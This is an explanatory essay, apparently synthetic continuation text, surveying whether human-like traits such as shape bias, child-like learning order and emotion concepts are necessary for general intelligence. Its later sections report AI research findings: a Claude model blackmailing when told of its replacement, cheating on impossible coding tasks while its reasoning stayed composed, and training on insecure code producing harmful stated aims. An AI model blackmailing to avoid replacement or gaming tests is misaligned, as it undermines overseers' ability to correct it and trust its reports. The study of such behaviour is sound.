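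They make a similar claim about the visual cliff, an experiment in which babies hesitate to crawl across glass above a drop. The network trained in the infant order judged depth correctly in all three simulated scenes, and the shuffled network did not. But the task was only to pick the nearer of two markers, so guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Judging depth correctly also doesn't show a reluctance to cross a drop.

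Order can also matter for concepts. Infants distinguish living things from objects before they understand that a reaching hand has a goal. Devdiscourse's *Infant-like learning boosts AI efficiency and adaptability* (2025) describes an experiment in which Shify Treger and Shimon Ullman copied this sequence. One model learned to tell animate from inanimate things, then to predict what they would do next. Another learned both at once. The first model predicted more accurately, needed less data and did better with unfamiliar characters. This is evidence that an infant's order of learning can be efficient, but it doesn't show that learning both together fails, since the second model may catch up with more data.

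### Reaching a shape bias without an infancy

If hiding texture is what matters, more direct ways of hiding it should also produce shape bias. One is style transfer, which repaints each training picture in the style of another image, so that a cat may have the brushstrokes of a landscape. Texture is then an unreliable guide to what the picture shows, and a network has to use shape. Lu and colleagues report that networks trained this way are among the most shape-biased on the elephant-skin test. Researchers have also reported strong shape bias in very large vision models and in classifiers built from image generators, again without a simulated infancy.

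So a developmental route is not the only way to produce a strong shape bias, at least by the usual score. A defender could answer that the score is too easy. On IllusionBench, a ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred pictures found the hidden shape 14.3% of the time, compared with 36.2% for DVD-S. People combine the parts of an object into a whole, and Lu and colleagues conclude that such networks can score well on conflicting pictures without doing so.

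This is a good reason to use more than one test, but it supports only a weaker claim. DVD-S did better than the alternatives that Lu and colleagues tried, which doesn't show that every alternative would fail. A network trained on pictures shown as hidden outlines might do even better.

Large multimodal models also did badly on IllusionBench. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash identified 21.2% of the shapes and GPT-4o identified 15.2%, though newer models have since overtaken both. Lu and colleagues say they explicitly prompted these models to spot the shape. But in the prompt they quote, they tell the model to act as an image classifier and choose one of 1,000 labels, without mentioning a hidden shape. A model that answered with the scene may also have recognised the shape. This is a possible case of what Millière and Rathkopf call auxiliary oversight, and a second run with a clearer question would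 settle whether it is one.

### Child-sized data for language models

Children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, so by adolescence they have heard fewer than 100 million. Modern language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The BabyLM Challenge is a yearly competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track.

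A model can learn from less text without learning as a child does. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) review the challenge's first round, held in 2023. The most popular idea was curriculum learning, in which a model gets easier material before harder material. Thirteen teams (42%) tried some form of it. They sorted sentences by length, grammatical complexity, word frequency or predictability, and some enlarged the vocabulary as training went on. Most found no consistent improvement, though one entry was a clear exception and a few others made modest gains. One team compared a wide range of curricula against careful controls and found that none helped consistently.

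The model that won both text-only tracks, ELC-BERT, had no child-like curriculum. Its designers changed the architecture so that each layer received a weighted sum of the outputs of all the layers before it. They trained it on the larger track's text more than 450 times and on the smaller track's ten million words more than 2,000 times, far more repetition than any child hears. Yet ELC-BERT's overall score was higher than that of Llama 2, a much larger model trained on trillions of words.

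In later rounds the organisers encouraged other features of childhood. One track let a model learn from exchanges with a second model, roughly as a child learns from a parent, and another added pictures. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry with interaction beat the entries in the main text track, and no entry with pictures beat the organisers' own baselines. Few teams took part in either track, so the results are better evidence of how hard these methods are to use than of their limits. In the 2024 round, entries with more computation tended to score higher, so the organisers capped training at roughly ten passes through the text.

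Some newer results are more favourable to staged training. In *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), the winner of the language-understanding track used a curriculum and averaged 60.99, compared with 59.70 for a comparable model without one. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track learned by guessing hidden words, using a method that adapted which words to hide as training went on. That method changes training over time, but it was not designed to resemble a childhood.

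The failed curricula are evidence against particular ways of sorting text, and sorting text is a crude imitation of how children learn. A parent who says "ball" is often holding one, and chooses easier or harder words based on the child's reaction. Sentences sorted by length come with neither an object to look at nor a speaker who adjusts to the learner.

Warstadt and colleagues also mention Steuer and colleagues, who found no correlation between a model's benchmark scores and how well it predicted measurements of human language processing. This suggests that models can get better at language without imitating human speakers more closely.

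Language models also become fluent without learning words in the order that children do. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, compares parents' reports of their babies' vocabulary with measurements from language models. The first words babies learn include "mommy" and "yum yum". Models first learn the most frequent words in their training text, such as "on", "you" and "his", which children learn much later. Fyshe suspects that the difference in training may explain some of the models' remaining faults, such as offensive language and a reliance on memorised text. That could be right, but confirming it would require an experiment in which more child-like training removes those faults.

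### A critical period that models don't have

People who start a second language after childhood usually find it harder to learn by immersion than young children do. Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language entirely, but some Korean children adopted by French families, a few as old as eight, later recognised no Korean. Psychologists call this pattern a critical period, and disagree about its cause. The brain may become less adaptable as it matures, or mastering one language may itself make any network less adaptable.

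The strongest form of the second explanation is that every successful learner will show a critical period. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) looked for a counterexample.

Researchers trained two kinds of small language model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens of each language. Some models learned both languages from the start, like a child in a bilingual home. Others went through the German or Finnish text six times and then switched entirely to English, like someone who emigrates and stops using their first language. People usually end up with better English if they grow up with both languages, but the models that switched did as well as the bilingual ones or better.

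The models also failed to retain a first language as people do. In a second experiment, they learned English first and rapidly lost nearly all of it once the English training stopped. Both results held when the models went through the training data for each language 48 times instead of six. These models therefore learned two languages without showing a critical period, which refutes the claim that all successful learners must have one. The result is only weak evidence that brain maturation causes the critical period in people, because brains and language models differ in many other ways.

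Constantinescu and colleagues then gave the models a critical period on purpose. When the second language began, they added a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for the first. Training minimised

error on the second language + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large λ the models kept their first language and learned hardly any of the second. With a small λ they learned the second and lost the first. In between, they showed a broadly human pattern, with some of the first language preserved and a worse command of the second.

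The human-like version had difficulty with a second language, which is a weakness in any learner, but it kept its first, and a general intelligence surely needs to keep what it has learned. However, the models also forgot nothing, without any penalty, when they continued to see their first language alongside the new one. So even if a general intelligence has to remember, it doesn't follow that it has to become less able to learn.

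### Four tests of necessity

Lu and colleagues showed that a developmental route can produce a human-like behaviour, but not that nothing else can, or that general intelligence requires the behaviour. Four kinds of experiment bear on those missing steps:

1. Keep the training data the same and change the order.
2. Produce the behaviour by some other method.
3. Remove the behaviour from a capable system.
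4. Look for capable systems that never had it.

Changing the order of experiences during training tests whether their sequence matters or only which experiences are included. Researchers can do this easily with networks, but it is nearly impossible with children, though they can control what newly hatched chicks see. For the shape bias, both the order and the experiences included made a difference. Producing the same behaviour by another method would be more direct evidence against the developmental claim, and training on style-transferred images has produced a shape bias on the usual measure.

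These experiments used only image classifiers, so whether general intelligence requires a shape bias remains open. General intelligence doesn't require the visual diet itself, since people who are blind from birth have general intelligence without ever going through it. Children born with cataracts can have lasting trouble perceiving how the features of a face are arranged, even after surgery. This may mean that early blurred vision matters for one human skill, but these children are not less intelligent in general.

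Removing the behaviour would be more informative. Researchers could take a broadly capable model with a strong shape bias, retrain it until it relied on texture, and then test it on a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones and ones without pictures. They would also need a second copy retrained by the same amount on something irrelevant, because any heavy retraining can damage a model. If only the texture-based copy got worse, the shape bias had contributed to more than naming objects.

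Even that would show only that this model depended on the shape bias. The experimenters would have to let the damaged model keep learning and see whether it found another way to do the same tasks. If it recovered without regaining the bias, even a system built around the bias could do the tasks without it.

The nearest experiments so far did the opposite and added a human trait. Adding a critical period made models worse at learning a second language, and the stronger doses of simulated infancy made networks less accurate on ordinary pictures. Both results are evidence against the idea that more human-likeness always means more ability. But DVD-P became more accurate as well as more shape-biased, so the effect depends on the trait and the dose.

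Of the four tests, only the search for capable systems that lack the behaviour can refute a claim about general intelligence outright. Its results are also the hardest to judge, because they depend on which systems count as generally intelligent. If current language models do, as Chen and colleagues argue, a search among them would probably find a counterexample, such as a model with a weak shape bias or an unchildlike order of learning. Those who reject that argument would call the same model capable but narrow, and it would then refute only smaller claims, such as that fluency requires learning nouns first.

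If the search finds nothing, the feature may be necessary, or nobody may have built the right system yet. Researchers try to settle such questions by proof instead, using selection theorems, which derive an agent's internal structure from its good performance.

### How much each result should count

Bayes' theorem gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. Let N be the claim that a feature is necessary for general intelligence, and E be the result of an experiment. Then

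P(N | E) = P(E | N) P(N) / [P(E | N) P(N) + P(E | not N) P(not N)].

P(N) is how probable the claim seemed before the result, and P(N | E) is how probable it should seem after it. The size of the change depends on how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The examples below use a starting probability of 0.5, and their other numbers are invented for illustration.

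The visual diet result barely changes the probability of necessity, which stays at about 0.5. An image classifier is about as likely to gain a shape bias from a simulated infancy whether or not general intelligence requires one.

A more relevant result would be a system that has the feature and turns out to be generally intelligent. Suppose that this success had a probability of 0.8 if the feature is necessary and 0.7 if it is merely useful. The new probability is

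0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.53.

The success was likely either way, so it is very weak evidence of necessity, however impressive the system may be.

Failures without the feature are stronger evidence that it is necessary. Suppose ten teams try to build a general intelligence without it, and all ten fail. If the feature is necessary, they were certain to fail. If it is unnecessary, and each team had a 10% chance of success, the probability of all ten failing is 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The probability that the feature is necessary rises to 1 / (1 + 0.35), or 0.74. Reaching 0.95 would take 28 such failures.

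This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that each team had a reasonable chance of success. If all ten teams used the same architecture and failed for the same reason, their results count for little more than one failure, which would raise the probability only to 0.53. If each team had only a 1% chance of success, ten independent failures would also raise it only to about 0.53. Most past failures to build a general intelligence are similarly weak evidence, because the machines of the time would probably have failed with or without the feature.

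If the feature is necessary, no system can be generally intelligent without it. One clear case of a generally intelligent system that lacks the feature would therefore reduce the probability of necessity to zero, whatever the earlier successes and failures had suggested. A doubtful case would reduce it less. If there were a 1% chance of a mistaken report when the feature is necessary, and a 10% chance of a report when it is not, the probability of necessity would fall from 0.5 to 0.09. The remaining questions would be whether the system was in fact generally intelligent and whether it lacked the feature.

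## How the environment shapes which behaviours appear

An ant crossing a beach follows a crooked path as it turns aside for a pebble, climbs a ridge of sand at an angle and backs away from a steep slope. Herbert Simon, who later proposed with Newell that intelligence requires symbols, used this example in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969). The path looks complicated, but Simon thought the ant was fairly simple. It knows roughly where home is and deals with each obstacle as it comes, so most of the path's complexity comes from the beach. Another small creature with its home in the same place might well take a similar path.

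Simon suggested that people are fairly simple and that much of the complexity in their behaviour comes from their surroundings. He proposed treating the contents of their memory as part of those surroundings. If he was right, a machine may behave like a person because both face the same obstacles, not because intelligence requires that behaviour.

### The human niche

The AI researcher Pierre-Yves Oudeyer applies a similar idea to intelligence in an interview with Manfred Eppe, *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021). He doubts that any single scale could rank ants, dogs and people. Each species evolved to solve the problems of its own niche, the setting and way of life it depends on. Ants solve problems of extreme climates and chemistry that people handle badly, and an animal that finds its way by smell could reasonably consider people unintelligent.

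In Oudeyer's view, the human niche is unusual because it consists largely of other people, who keep changing it. They constantly invent tools, words, games and rules, and every child has to learn the latest ones. Ants also live in complex societies, but they don't invent new customs and pass them on. Oudeyer concludes that a machine would have to cope with this changing human social world to be intelligent in it.

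His conclusion applies only to machines in the human world. A machine that works as a receptionist has to understand that "Could you possibly find Dr Shah?" is a request, not a question about its abilities. A machine that repairs cables on the seabed and never meets anyone doesn't need to understand this. Human environments may therefore require some human-like behaviour even if intelligence does not. The receptionist still has to understand people more than it has to resemble them, since it must notice that a visitor is angry but need not get angry itself.

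Oudeyer also says that human intelligence "is not general at all", because people are bad at so many problems. But his account helps explain why people are as general as they are. A niche whose rules keep changing favours anyone who can learn unfamiliar tasks, which is a large part of general intelligence. These changes can be natural as well as cultural. A machine in an unstable natural environment might need to learn just as flexibly, without needing conversation or manners.

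### Adding up every environment

Oudeyer compares intelligences niche by niche. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter instead combined all possible environments into one score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

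- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the agent's expected value in μ, which is the total reward it can expect to collect there. It lies between 0 and 1.
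- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The formula doesn't refer to people, and Legg and Hutter put no limits on the agent's internal workings. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the formula "non-anthropocentric" for this reason.

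One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how an environment can reward planning. An agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. In round k it can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb for no reward. After climbing it always slides down in the next round, and the reward for sliding in round k is 2^(−k). Resting in rounds 1 and 2 earns 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05. Climbing in round 1 and sliding in round 2 earns 1/4, over five times as much. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest forever. In another of their examples, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it needs to remember what it just did but doesn't need to plan.

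Someone still has to decide how much each environment counts. Legg and Hutter can't weight them equally because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

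As in Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale, which of two agents is more intelligent can depend on how the environments are weighted. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A collects 0.9 of the possible reward in the first and 0.2 in the second, while agent B collects 0.4 and 0.8.

| | Value in environment 1 | Value in environment 2 | Score with weights 0.75 and 0.25 | Score with weights 0.25 and 0.75 |
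|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.375 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With the first pair of weights, A scores 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725 and beats B. When the weights are reversed, B wins. A comes out ahead whenever the first environment has more than 6/11 of the total weight, or about 55%. (These weights are only for illustration. In Legg and Hutter's formula, one weight is always 1, 2, 4, 8 or some higher power of two times the other.)

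Suppose the first environment is a market where traders haggle and the second is an empty mine. A does well in the market because it haggles as people do. Whether this human-like agent is the more intelligent one depends on how much weight markets get compared with mines.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives less weight to environments that take more bits to describe. They note that even chess gets a small weight, so the chess computer Deep Blue scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), and a market full of people would presumably take far more bits. Skills that are useful only among people therefore add almost nothing to an agent's score. An agent could lack them and still be extremely intelligent by this measure, though one that learned well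 enough to score highly in other environments might pick them up anyway.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of reference computer is another problem, because switching computers can lengthen the shortest program for an environment by a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter expect that number to be small for any reasonable computer, but ten extra bits reduce a weight by a factor of 1,024. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded that this choice makes the measure entirely subjective. K also cannot be computed exactly, so nobody can calculate an agent's score. The formula is more useful for showing how a verdict about intelligence depends on the choice of environments than for measuring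 a real machine.

### Scarce apples and lone wolves

Experimenters can test the effect of an environment by changing it while keeping the learner the same. Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). Their agents used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards.

In a game called Gathering, two agents collected apples, which were worth one point each and grew back after a delay. An agent could also fire a beam at its rival, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a while. Removing the rival earned no points, but it left the shooter alone with the apples. When apples were plentiful, the agents mostly collected them without shooting. When the experimenters made apples scarce, the agents learned to shoot much more often.

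In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chased prey. When one caught it, every wolf within a certain distance received a reward, which was higher if both were there. The distance and the size of this bonus affected whether the wolves learned to hunt together or alone. Leibo and colleagues then played policies from the more cooperative settings against policies from the less cooperative ones. The payoffs included all three classic game theory dilemmas they were looking for, among them the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

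People also fight over scarce food, and these agents began to do so without any human examples to copy. This is convergence, because removing a competitor helps when there isn't enough for both. The same learners were fairly peaceful when there were plenty of apples, so the result doesn't show that general intelligence requires aggression. Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' neural networks. Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, so the effect of greater capacity depended on the game.

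### Hide-and-seek

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a richer environment in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. The hiders gained points when they were all hidden and lost points when the seekers could see any of them. The seekers' scoring was the reverse. The hiders had time to prepare at the start of each game. Neither team got points for using objects.

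Over hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek, each team kept changing the problem the other had to solve, and both learned tactics that a child who knew the rules might well have tried. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the barricades, so the hiders began locking the ramps first.

The seekers' next strategy was much less human. They used a locked ramp to climb on top of a box, then rode the box across the floor to the hiders' shelter. The simulation let an agent push itself along while holding a box, even if it was standing on that box, which a person can't do with a real crate. In other versions, hiders exploited errors in the simulated physics to get rid of ramps, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp against a wall at the right angle.

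The agents learned both the human-like and the unhuman strategies through the same method and with the same rewards. Barricades work in both the simulation and a real house because they block sight and movement, whereas riding a box works only in the simulation. The agents resembled people where the simulated world resembled the real one, much as Simon would have expected.

### Chicks and their digital twins

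Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University tried to give animals and machines the same surroundings. Newly hatched chicks spent their first days in chambers where the only object they could see was a virtual one turning on a screen. Chicks stay close to the first conspicuous thing they see, much as they would to a mother. In the tests, one screen showed the familiar object from a new angle and another showed a different object. A chick that recognised the familiar object would spend more time near it.

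In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for View-Invariant Object Recognition* (2023), Denizhan Pak and colleagues raised artificial agents in virtual copies of these chambers. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for curiosity instead of food or points. Some of them came to prefer the object they had grown up with, as chicks do. But almost all the chicks could recognise that object from new angles, while the agents' recognition tended to depend on the angle. The agents also differed from each other much more than the chicks did.

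In another study that year, *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Lalit Pandey and colleagues trained image networks on simulated views from inside the chamber. The networks learned to give similar descriptions to images seen close together in time, and they solved the same recognition tasks as the chicks. A chick-like environment can therefore be enough for chick-like recognition, but only with a suitable learning method. The comparison with Pak's agents is imperfect because these networks only processed images, while the agents also had to move around.

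More recently, the laboratory extended the method to social behaviour. *Parallel Development of Social Behavior in Biological and Artificial Fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) describes artificial fish raised in virtual tanks, again with rewards for curiosity. They learned to swim in groups and prefer companions like those they had grown up with, as real fish do. Nobody programmed them to be sociable, so a general learning method and a tank of other fish can produce behaviour that looks like a special social instinct. Real fish may still have evolved this behaviour rather than learning it as the artificial fish did.

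### Human text as an environment

A language model's first environment is a huge collection of text. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how each piece of text continues. In post-training, developers adjust it to give the kind of replies they want. The text shapes the model's behaviour much as the beach shapes the path of Simon's ant, except that people wrote most of the text.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, use this training to explain why AI assistants act like people. They argue that a model learns in pre-training to simulate the many characters in its text, because predicting what people write requires some grasp of what they want and believe. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has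 to represent David's conflict. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character.

This would explain some odd behaviour. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Developers have no obvious reason to reward such claims, but similar statements about people are common in the training text.

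The training text also contains fictional machines. When experimenters began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, which is familiar from stories about AI taking over the world. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that particular goal. So the model's behaviour resembles that of characters in the text, whether or not they are human.

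Experiments that change the training data are more convincing than anecdotes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure computer code made it say, in unrelated conversations, that it wanted to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, the training made the Assistant more like someone who would sabotage code without being asked. If so, the harmful effect should disappear when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, since a helpful person might then write it. Other researchers found that it does. Tice and colleagues (2026) changed the pre-training text and found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

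Some mistakes fit the account less well. Language models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the letters in "strawberry". In a single reply, Claude Haiku 4.5 said that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then that it was correct. Marks and colleagues compare such models to an author who believes that water boils at 50°C and so can't write a character who knows better. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account hard to test by behaviour alone, because human-like behaviour counts as support while unhuman mistakes are treated as failures to portray the character accurately.

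Evidence from inside the models avoids this difficulty. Researchers have found that models represent the Assistant using many of the same internal patterns they use for characters in stories, and that these patterns exist before post-training. But Marks and colleagues warn that patterns inherited from pre-training may be easier to find than new ones.

Some of a model's goals may come from something other than a character. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose between a task the model preferred (heads) and one it disliked (tails). When the model continued the user's words, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the experiment, the post-trained model generally favoured the outcome it preferred, while the same model before post-training usually put the chance near 50%. Post-training had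 evidently changed how the model continued the user's text, as well as what the Assistant said.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

In a separate Anthropic study, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for one human-like feature, emotion concepts, inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave a characteristic pattern for each word, which they call an emotion vector.

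The vectors responded to situations as well as words. The pattern for "terrified" was stronger when a user reported taking a dangerous dose of a painkiller and feeling great than when the dose was safe, although only the number in the message differed. The arrangement of the vectors also resembled how psychologists describe emotions, mainly by how pleasant and how intense they are. Across the 45 words that also appeared in a study of people, the vectors' main dimension correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.81, and the next with their ratings of intensity at 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match.

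To test whether the vectors affected behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened them while the model chose between pairs of activities. They scored the activities with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Strengthening "blissful" as the model read an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" strengthened and about 15% with "hostile" strengthened.

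Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early version of the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time in test scenarios where it learned that a company was about to replace it. Strengthening the concept "desperate" made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. Strengthening "desperate" also made the model cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed so composed that someone reading only the text would not have known that anything like desperation was involved.

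These patterns are partly human-like in process as well as in their effects, but they differ from human emotions in important ways. A person who gets terrible news stays sad for a while, even when reading something cheerful. The vectors instead track whichever emotion matters to the text at that moment, and they apply equally to Claude, the user and characters in a story. Claude also has no heart rate or hormones. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything.

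### Why inherited resemblance is weak evidence

The emotion vectors probably come from human text. They responded in largely similar ways before and after post-training, and learning about emotions helps a model predict what people write. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, so a model trained to predict both letters would probably represent anger whether or not general intelligence requires emotions. Like the visual diet result, this finding therefore barely changes the probability that human-like behaviour is necessary for general intelligence.

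Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find the arrangement of the vectors very surprising either. They expect that a much simpler program would produce something similar from the same stories, or even from the emotion words alone. Nobody would call such a program generally intelligent, so this kind of resemblance isn't enough to show general intelligence.

A trait that a model inherits from human text could still be one that every capable system needs, such as some way of abandoning a plan that isn't working. Whether capable agents need variables that work like emotions can be settled partly by proof. But some inherited traits seem to do no good. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic when playing the video game Pokémon, and its reasoning tended to get worse when it did. The panic is easier to explain as something the model picked up from human writing than as something it needed to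 play well.

Finding the same trait in a second language model adds little evidence, since both models probably learned from much of the same text. Finding it in a capable system trained without human data would be much more informative. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go without such data, and that any goals those networks have can't come from human characters.

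### A cat and a child in the same home

A cat and a child can grow up in the same home with the same people, but only the child learns to talk. Simon's comparison allowed for such differences, because he specified that the creature that might retrace the ant's path was small and had its home in the same place. A dog would step over the pebbles and a gull would fly over them, so neither would take the ant's path.

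Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that intelligence arises from an agent's environment together with its "specific form", meaning its body and its internal structures and processes. What an environment allows an agent to do, which psychologists call its affordances, therefore depends on the agent too. For example, a cat can sit on a high shelf that a toddler can't reach. Minai concludes that agents can be generally intelligent in infinitely many ways, and expects future AI agents to have affordances very different from people's.

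The agent's objective also matters. When Baker and colleagues rewarded agents in the hide-and-seek world for reaching new situations instead of for hiding or seeking, the agents' behaviour involved fewer skills that people would recognise. Oudeyer's team saw the opposite effect when they rewarded a learner for a particular kind of curiosity, exploring whatever improved its predictions or its control. Given an artificial vocal tract, the learner went through phases of vocal development very similar to an infant's. It acquired this part of human development from its body and objective, without a programmed schedule or a human home.

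It's also doubtful that the cat and the child share an environment. Adults talk to the child, correct its mistakes and send it to school. In *Synthetic Cognitive Development*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2014) attribute the predictable stages of childhood partly to such steady influences from parents, peers and society, and partly to genes. They deny that cognitive development requires predictable stages. In Legg and Hutter's terms, two agents can be in the same environment μ and still have different experiences, because what happens next depends on what each has done.

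A robot living with the family could therefore turn out like the child, like the cat or like neither. If it learned to talk, the cause could be the home, the robot's design or the way the family treated it. Experimenters could separate these causes by putting different robots in the same home, or copies of one robot in different homes. If every robot in one home showed the same behaviour, that behaviour might be necessary in that home. It would be necessary for general intelligence only if every capable robot also showed it in every other home, including homes without people.

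## What has been proved necessary for capable agents

A selection theorem can cover every capable robot in every possible home, which nobody could test individually. It has to show that good performance requires a feature, not just that the feature would help. Engineers have known since the 1970s, for example, that a controller can act optimally by tracking the probability of each hidden state of its surroundings. As Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, this doesn't show that a controller must track these probabilities to act optimally.

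Most selection theorems concern world models. A world model is information inside an agent from which someone could predict how the agent's actions would affect its environment. People seem to have one, since they can often tell before lifting a sofa that it will get stuck on the stairs. If every capable agent needs a world model, people and capable machines have at least one important feature in common.

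### Brooks's robots and the good regulator

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1991) described mobile robots made of many parts that ran in parallel, each linking sensing directly to action. One part might steer away from obstacles while another headed for open space. No central part held a description of the room, yet the robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look at a chair doesn't need to store a description of it.

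An older theorem, from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", seems to contradict him. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. But Richens, Abel and colleagues argue in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the proof shows much less than the title claims. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. Conant and Ashby count this fixed rule as a model of the system.

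A fixed rule can ignore the system completely. A brick keeps the lid on a dustbin by pushing down equally hard in calm weather and in a gale. Its rule assigns the same action to every state of the weather, so it would count as a model of the weather, although nobody could use it to make a forecast.

Leonard Savage's well-known theorem in decision theory falls short in a different way, because the beliefs it attributes to an agent don't have to be true. It shows that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it had beliefs about the world and were maximising expected utility. Richens and colleagues note that one might even fit beliefs and preferences to an agent that acts entirely at random. To establish that an agent knows something about its real environment, a theorem must involve tasks that a brick or a random agent would fail.

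### How choices reveal predictions

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider environments with a finite number of states. The agent always sees the current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an accurate estimate of all these probabilities.

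The agent receives a goal and follows a fixed rule for pursuing it. The goal may be a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent with failure rate δ must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

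The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot has to deal with a stiff switch that works with probability P each time the robot tries it. The robot can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then try the switch ten times and have it work at most *k* times
- press a blue button, then try the switch ten times and have it work more than *k* times

The robot has to commit itself with its first action. If P is 0.3, its chances are as follows.

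| *k* | Chance of success after red | Chance of success after blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The better choice changes from blue to red at *k* = 3. An observer who saw only which button the robot pressed for each *k* could divide 3 by 10 to estimate P as 0.3.

The estimate is less precise when the robot is less competent. With δ = 0.4, the robot could also press red at *k* = 2, because 38% is just over six tenths of 62%. It still couldn't press red at *k* = 1 or blue at *k* = 3, so the observer's estimate would be either 0.2 or 0.3. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a complete world model.

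Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

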